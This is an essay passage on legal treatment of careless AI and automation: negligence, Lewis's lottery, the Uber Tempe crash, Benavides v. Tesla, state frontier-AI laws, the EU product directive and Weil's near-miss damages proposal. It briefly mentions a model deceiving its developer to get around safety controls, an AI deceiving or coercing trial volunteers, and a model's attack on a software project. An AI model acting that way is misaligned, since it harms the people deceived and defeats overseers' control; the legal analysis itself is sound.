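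## How courts and laws treat carelessness with and without harm

A developer can catch a careless agent before release, but a court usually hears about one only after somebody gets hurt. In the careless version of the two-firms example, the dead patient's family can sue Alder for negligence, but nobody can sue Birch for it, even though Birch skipped the same test. Other laws apply before anyone is hurt, and some now cover AI developers.

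### Where the law makes results count

In common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused damage as a result. How much a careless firm pays therefore depends on luck, which affects whether anyone gets hurt and how badly. Because damages include lost earnings, the firm may also owe far more for disabling a young surgeon than for disabling a pensioner.

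Criminal law depends less on results because it also punishes attempts, though usually more lightly than completed crimes. In England, a life sentence is mandatory for murder but only the maximum for attempted murder. By contrast, the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, grades most attempts the same as the completed crime, except for the gravest felonies. The law of attempts would not apply to Birch, because an attempt requires intent and Birch wanted its patients to be well.

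Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The table shows who would be liable to a patient's family, assuming the misread date caused the death.

| Claim | Careless Alder | Careless Birch | Careful Alder | Careful Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
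| Strict product liability | Liable if the agent was defective | Not liable | Liable if the agent was defective | Not liable |

Both kinds of claim distinguish Alder from Birch. Strict liability can also make Alder pay in the careful version, where nobody is to blame. Kiener's strict answerability can also apply without blame, but strict liability gives the family money and not necessarily an explanation.

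### Lewis's lottery

David Lewis found it hard to see why criminals should get lighter sentences when they fail. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice, but Dee kills his victim and Dum misses. They are equally wicked and dangerous. The law also has the same reason to deter both, since nobody who attempts a murder separately chooses whether to succeed.

Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), considers a defence of punishing successful attempts more than failed ones, which is that success is evidence of a more determined attempt. He agrees that determined attempts deserve more punishment, but thinks success is much too unreliable a sign of them. Even if older criminals tended to be more determined, and age was a better guide than success, it would still be unjust to lengthen a sentence because of the offender's age.

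He then offers a new defence, which starts from an imaginary system and changes it little by little:

1. Courts convict everyone who tries to kill, whether or not the victim dies, and make each of them draw a straw. A short straw means death and a long one means freedom. Someone who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones.
2. An official draws the straws before the trial and announces the result.
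3. Criminals with long straws get a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously.
4. The official stops using straws and re-enacts the crime with a stand-in victim. The criminal loses if the stand-in dies, so his risk matches the one he imposed.
5. The original crime takes the place of the re-enactment. The criminal loses if his victim died.

The last system is roughly the one we have. Lewis thinks none of the changes makes the system less just, so our practice is exactly as just as drawing straws. On this view, Dee and Dum are equally guilty and get the same punishment, which is exposure to a risk. The victim's death doesn't show that Dee is guiltier, just as drawing a short straw wouldn't. A legal system could therefore punish by results and still accept the control principle.

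Such a lottery may still be unfair. People often accept equal chances as equal treatment when they cannot divide a burden, but here equally guilty people end up with very different punishments. Lewis thought the defenders of the lottery had the better arguments but were probably wrong. On whether present practice is fair, he wrote, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

A student quoted in the class notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) objected that Lewis shows at most that a lottery would be acceptable, and gives no reason to want one. Lewis's partial answer is that if the crime itself serves as the draw, the court never has to work out how large the risk was. This would help with AI, since few courts could calculate that a release carried a risk of one in 50,000. But a footnote in his paper suggests a more serious problem. If the victim's chance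 of dying were exactly 50%, it would be just as fair to execute the criminals whose victims survived. Hardly anybody would accept that system, so people who want harsher sentences for completed crimes are probably not thinking of the death as a draw.

Negligence also fits the lottery less well than attempted murder does. Dum goes to prison for a while, but Birch pays nothing and may never find out that it took part in the lottery. The odds can be unfair too, since two firms that impose the same risk face different chances of paying if only one firm's victims can afford lawyers.

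### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the human operator, and had switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

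The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The other contributing causes it listed were that Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had affected her judgment, and that Arizona had not overseen the testing properly.

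Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The cut is good evidence of a poor process because General Motors' Cruise was using two operators, which shows without hindsight that the precaution was available. Uber's later improvements are weaker evidence. The company told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but Uber's ability to fix the flaw after a death does not prove that it should have found the flaw earlier.

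Judging Uber by its fleet's earlier record would have revealed little about the flaws in its testing program. Investigators counted 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. It struck a bent post by a cycle lane in one, and a parked car in the other after the operator had taken over to avoid oncoming traffic. Minor failures are a useful warning only if they come from the same flaw as the serious ones, and these mostly did not. A review of how the software handled people crossing mid-block, and of what Uber expected a lone operator to do about it, would have been much more informative.

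After the crash, Uber suspended its tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Negligent homicide requires a death, but endangerment requires only recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury. Vasquez could have been guilty of endangerment even if Herzberg had crossed the road safely, though it is hard to imagine anyone prosecuting her in that case.

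Vasquez partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since Uber chose to rely on one person's attention for hours at a time. But she could have put the phone away, and her fault does not reduce Uber's. The prosecutor's decision did not clear the company morally, because a weak safety culture can be blameworthy without being a provable crime. The NTSB did not settle whether Uber was to blame either, because it does not assign fault. Federal law also prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence.

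### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla.

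The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in Tesla's defense, describes three defects that the plaintiffs alleged in Autopilot's design. Drivers could use it on roads like the one where McGee crashed, no camera checked whether they were paying attention, and the car did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

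Florida courts may find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if not using a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under a Florida statute, the standard is the state of the art when the company made the product, not when the injury happened. This guards against hindsight, much like asking what an independent engineer would have said before the accident. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also stresses that the missing features were not yet customary. That is relevant but not decisive, because a precaution can be practical before most companies adopt it.

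An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This time the victims were not in the Tesla, and on 1 August 2025 the jury found against the company. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) says the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was

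0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million,

which Insurance Journal (2026) breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, all of it against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. This confuses Tesla's share of the fault with how serious that fault was. If McGee had also been drunk, Tesla's share would probably have been smaller, but its own conduct would have been no better. Tesla has a stronger argument under Florida law, which allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only on clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a state appeals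 court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, on a record that Tesla calls materially identical. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, was not persuaded and upheld the whole verdict in February 2026.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in March. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on Tesla's side, as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Tesla has argued that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than that share. The table shows what Tesla would owe in each case if the compensation does not change.

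| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Limit of three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| Limit equal to compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
| No punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Punitive damages are supposed to punish conduct, but a jury can award them only if somebody has a claim, which here required an injury. Tesla had sold the same design to many other drivers, and the design would have been just as good or bad if nobody had parked by that road. Tesla complains that the award is almost 10,000 times the comparable civil penalty, which is $21,000 per vehicle. But a design flaw affects every car that has it. For 10,000 cars the penalty would be

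10,000 × $21,000 = $210 million,

or slightly more than the jury awarded, although the statute also limits the total for a related series of violations. The comparison therefore does not show that the award was out of proportion to the conduct. It does show how much depends on whether one counts cars or victims.

The lawsuit also brought out evidence about Tesla's process that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In August, Tesla had called the accusation of a cover-up false and said the court had already rejected a claim of bad faith. A family with lawyers and a court order had this much trouble getting evidence, so someone whom a careless design has only endangered has almost no chance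 of finding out about the carelessness.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to follow certain processes, whatever the results. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

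Under SB 53, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

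New York uses the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

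Suppose laws like these covered Alder and Birch, and both firms had promised in their frameworks to run the test they skipped. The state could fine both, even though only Alder's release led to a death. An auditor who read Birch's records might find the omission while all its patients were still well. Fining firms whether or not they cause harm would fix much of the problem with negligence law, under which careless but lucky firms have little to fear.

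These laws would probably not apply to either firm, because a company that sells scheduling agents is unlikely to both develop a frontier model and have that much revenue. Even a large developer's framework may not cover missed appointments, because a flaw that kills one patient at a time falls well below California's threshold for catastrophic risk. The state defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

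The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that only just meets the threshold. The fine also gives developers some reason to make their frameworks vague, because a company that promises very little may avoid being fined for breaking its promises. Outside auditors and journalists can still criticise a weak framework.

Luck even affects what counts as an incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deception rule is the better example for a law meant to prevent disasters, because a theft that hasn't hurt anyone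 yet may be the best warning the state will get.

### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, requires harm but not carelessness. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

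The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. This includes AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The manufacturer in Matthias's lift example therefore could not escape liability just by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

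The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.
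- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded this defence.

In the careful version of the two-firms example, Alder would probably have to compensate the patient's family under these rules, even though it did nothing wrong. Birch would owe nothing because nobody was hurt. An agent that silently drops urgent appointments is arguably less safe than people are entitled to expect. The defence about undiscoverable defects would be unlikely to succeed, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether a competent developer would have thought to test for it.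 Anybody who had fed the agent that date format would have seen the problem.

This makes sense if the aim is to decide who should bear a loss. Alder can spread the cost over all its customers, but the family cannot. The directive provides only for compensation, so a court applying it does not have to decide how badly Alder behaved. The presumptions also answer the worry that a firm that controls all the test records can easily claim to have been careful. In Florida, the Benavides and Angulo lawyers had to build much of their case on expert witnesses, whose testimony Tesla is still challenging.

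### Charging for a catastrophe after a near miss

Liability after the event is limited because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller.

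Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose that a release carries a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is

$10 trillion / 100,000 = $100 million.

If the developer is worth $500 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so the liability it expects to face is only

$500 billion / 100,000 = $5 million.

The developer can ignore the other $95 million of the release's cost. Insurance would not solve this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. Weil calls such risks uninsurable.

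He would recover the missing amount from near misses, in which a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. In one of his examples, an AI system has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. These people can sue for their injuries. The court would add punitive damages for the much larger risk that the developer took by releasing a system that might behave like this. If the chance of such a case were one in 20, the right award would be

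20 × $95 million = $1.9 billion,

since a one in 20 chance of paying $1.9 billion costs the developer $95 million on average. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement here.

Weil's scheme closely resembles Lewis's lottery. Two developers who take the same risk face the same expected charge, but only the one that has a near miss pays. Lewis had no positive reason for using a lottery, but Weil does, because courts cannot collect the money after a catastrophe. If the charge is a price for risk, it need not imply that the unlucky developer is more to blame.

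The obvious difficulty is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If the jury puts it at one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the award falls from $1.9 billion to $190 million, and there may be no good evidence for either probability. Weil's supporters can reply that the present system in effect prices most of this risk at zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one. That is a good reason to charge something, but it does not show that a jury is the best body to decide how much. A regulator could hear from many experts and apply the same figure to every developer.

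The US Constitution may be a greater obstacle. If the trial participants in the example had lost $2 million between them, the punitive damages would be 950 times their compensation. Tesla is challenging an award with a ratio of less than five. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. But in 1993 the Court upheld a $10 million award that was 526 times the actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much larger losses. Weil's proposal depends on the same distinction between the harm that happened and the harm that was likely. Courts would have to extend that reasoning a long way, and legislatures may have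 to act first.

The proposal also depends on near misses happening and coming to light. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might cause one without a near miss first, or its near misses might not harm anyone in a way that supports a lawsuit. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project was alarming but did no damage, so it would be hard to find a plaintiff. Developers would also have a $1.9 billion incentive to hide a near miss or settle it quietly, while the state reporting laws are meant to get such incidents disclosed. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside those laws than in place of them.

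### What the law can show about blame

Judges and legislators have taken results into account for centuries, but much of this practice has explanations unrelated to blame. Negligence law requires damage because a court cannot compensate someone who has lost nothing. The EU directive can make a blameless company pay, so what a firm owes is not a measure of what it deserves. These explanations weaken the support that Moore and others who believe in moral luck might find in the law.

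Deterrence explains more of it. By the odds given earlier, a firm that supplies 5,000 hospitals should expect 0.1 deaths from the odd date format. If each death costs it $5 million in damages, the expected cost is $500,000, so a week-long test that costs $200,000 and removes the risk makes financial sense. The threat of damages gives both Alder and Birch a reason to test, although only Alder ends up paying. This holds only if the firms expect victims to sue and win. A firm that supplies a single hospital would expect to pay $100 and would save money by skipping the test.

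Proof also matters, because courts and prosecutors cannot investigate every careless act, and they learn where to look when someone dies. Uber's cars had been rear-ended before, but the long report on its safety culture came only after one of them killed someone. Even if the law treated Alder and Birch as equally to blame, prosecutors might still pursue Alder first, just because they knew about its carelessness.

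The lighter punishment of failed attempts is harder to explain in these ways. Dum has fired a gun at someone, so the court already knows what he did and has good reason to deter it. If lawmakers still want to punish Dee more, they may well believe that he deserves it. This is the best legal evidence that people think results matter in themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, particularly as the Model Penal Code treats most attempts and completed crimes alike. It is also evidence about punishment rather than blame, and some of Kneer and Machery's participants who blamed a lucky and an unlucky person equally still punished them differently.
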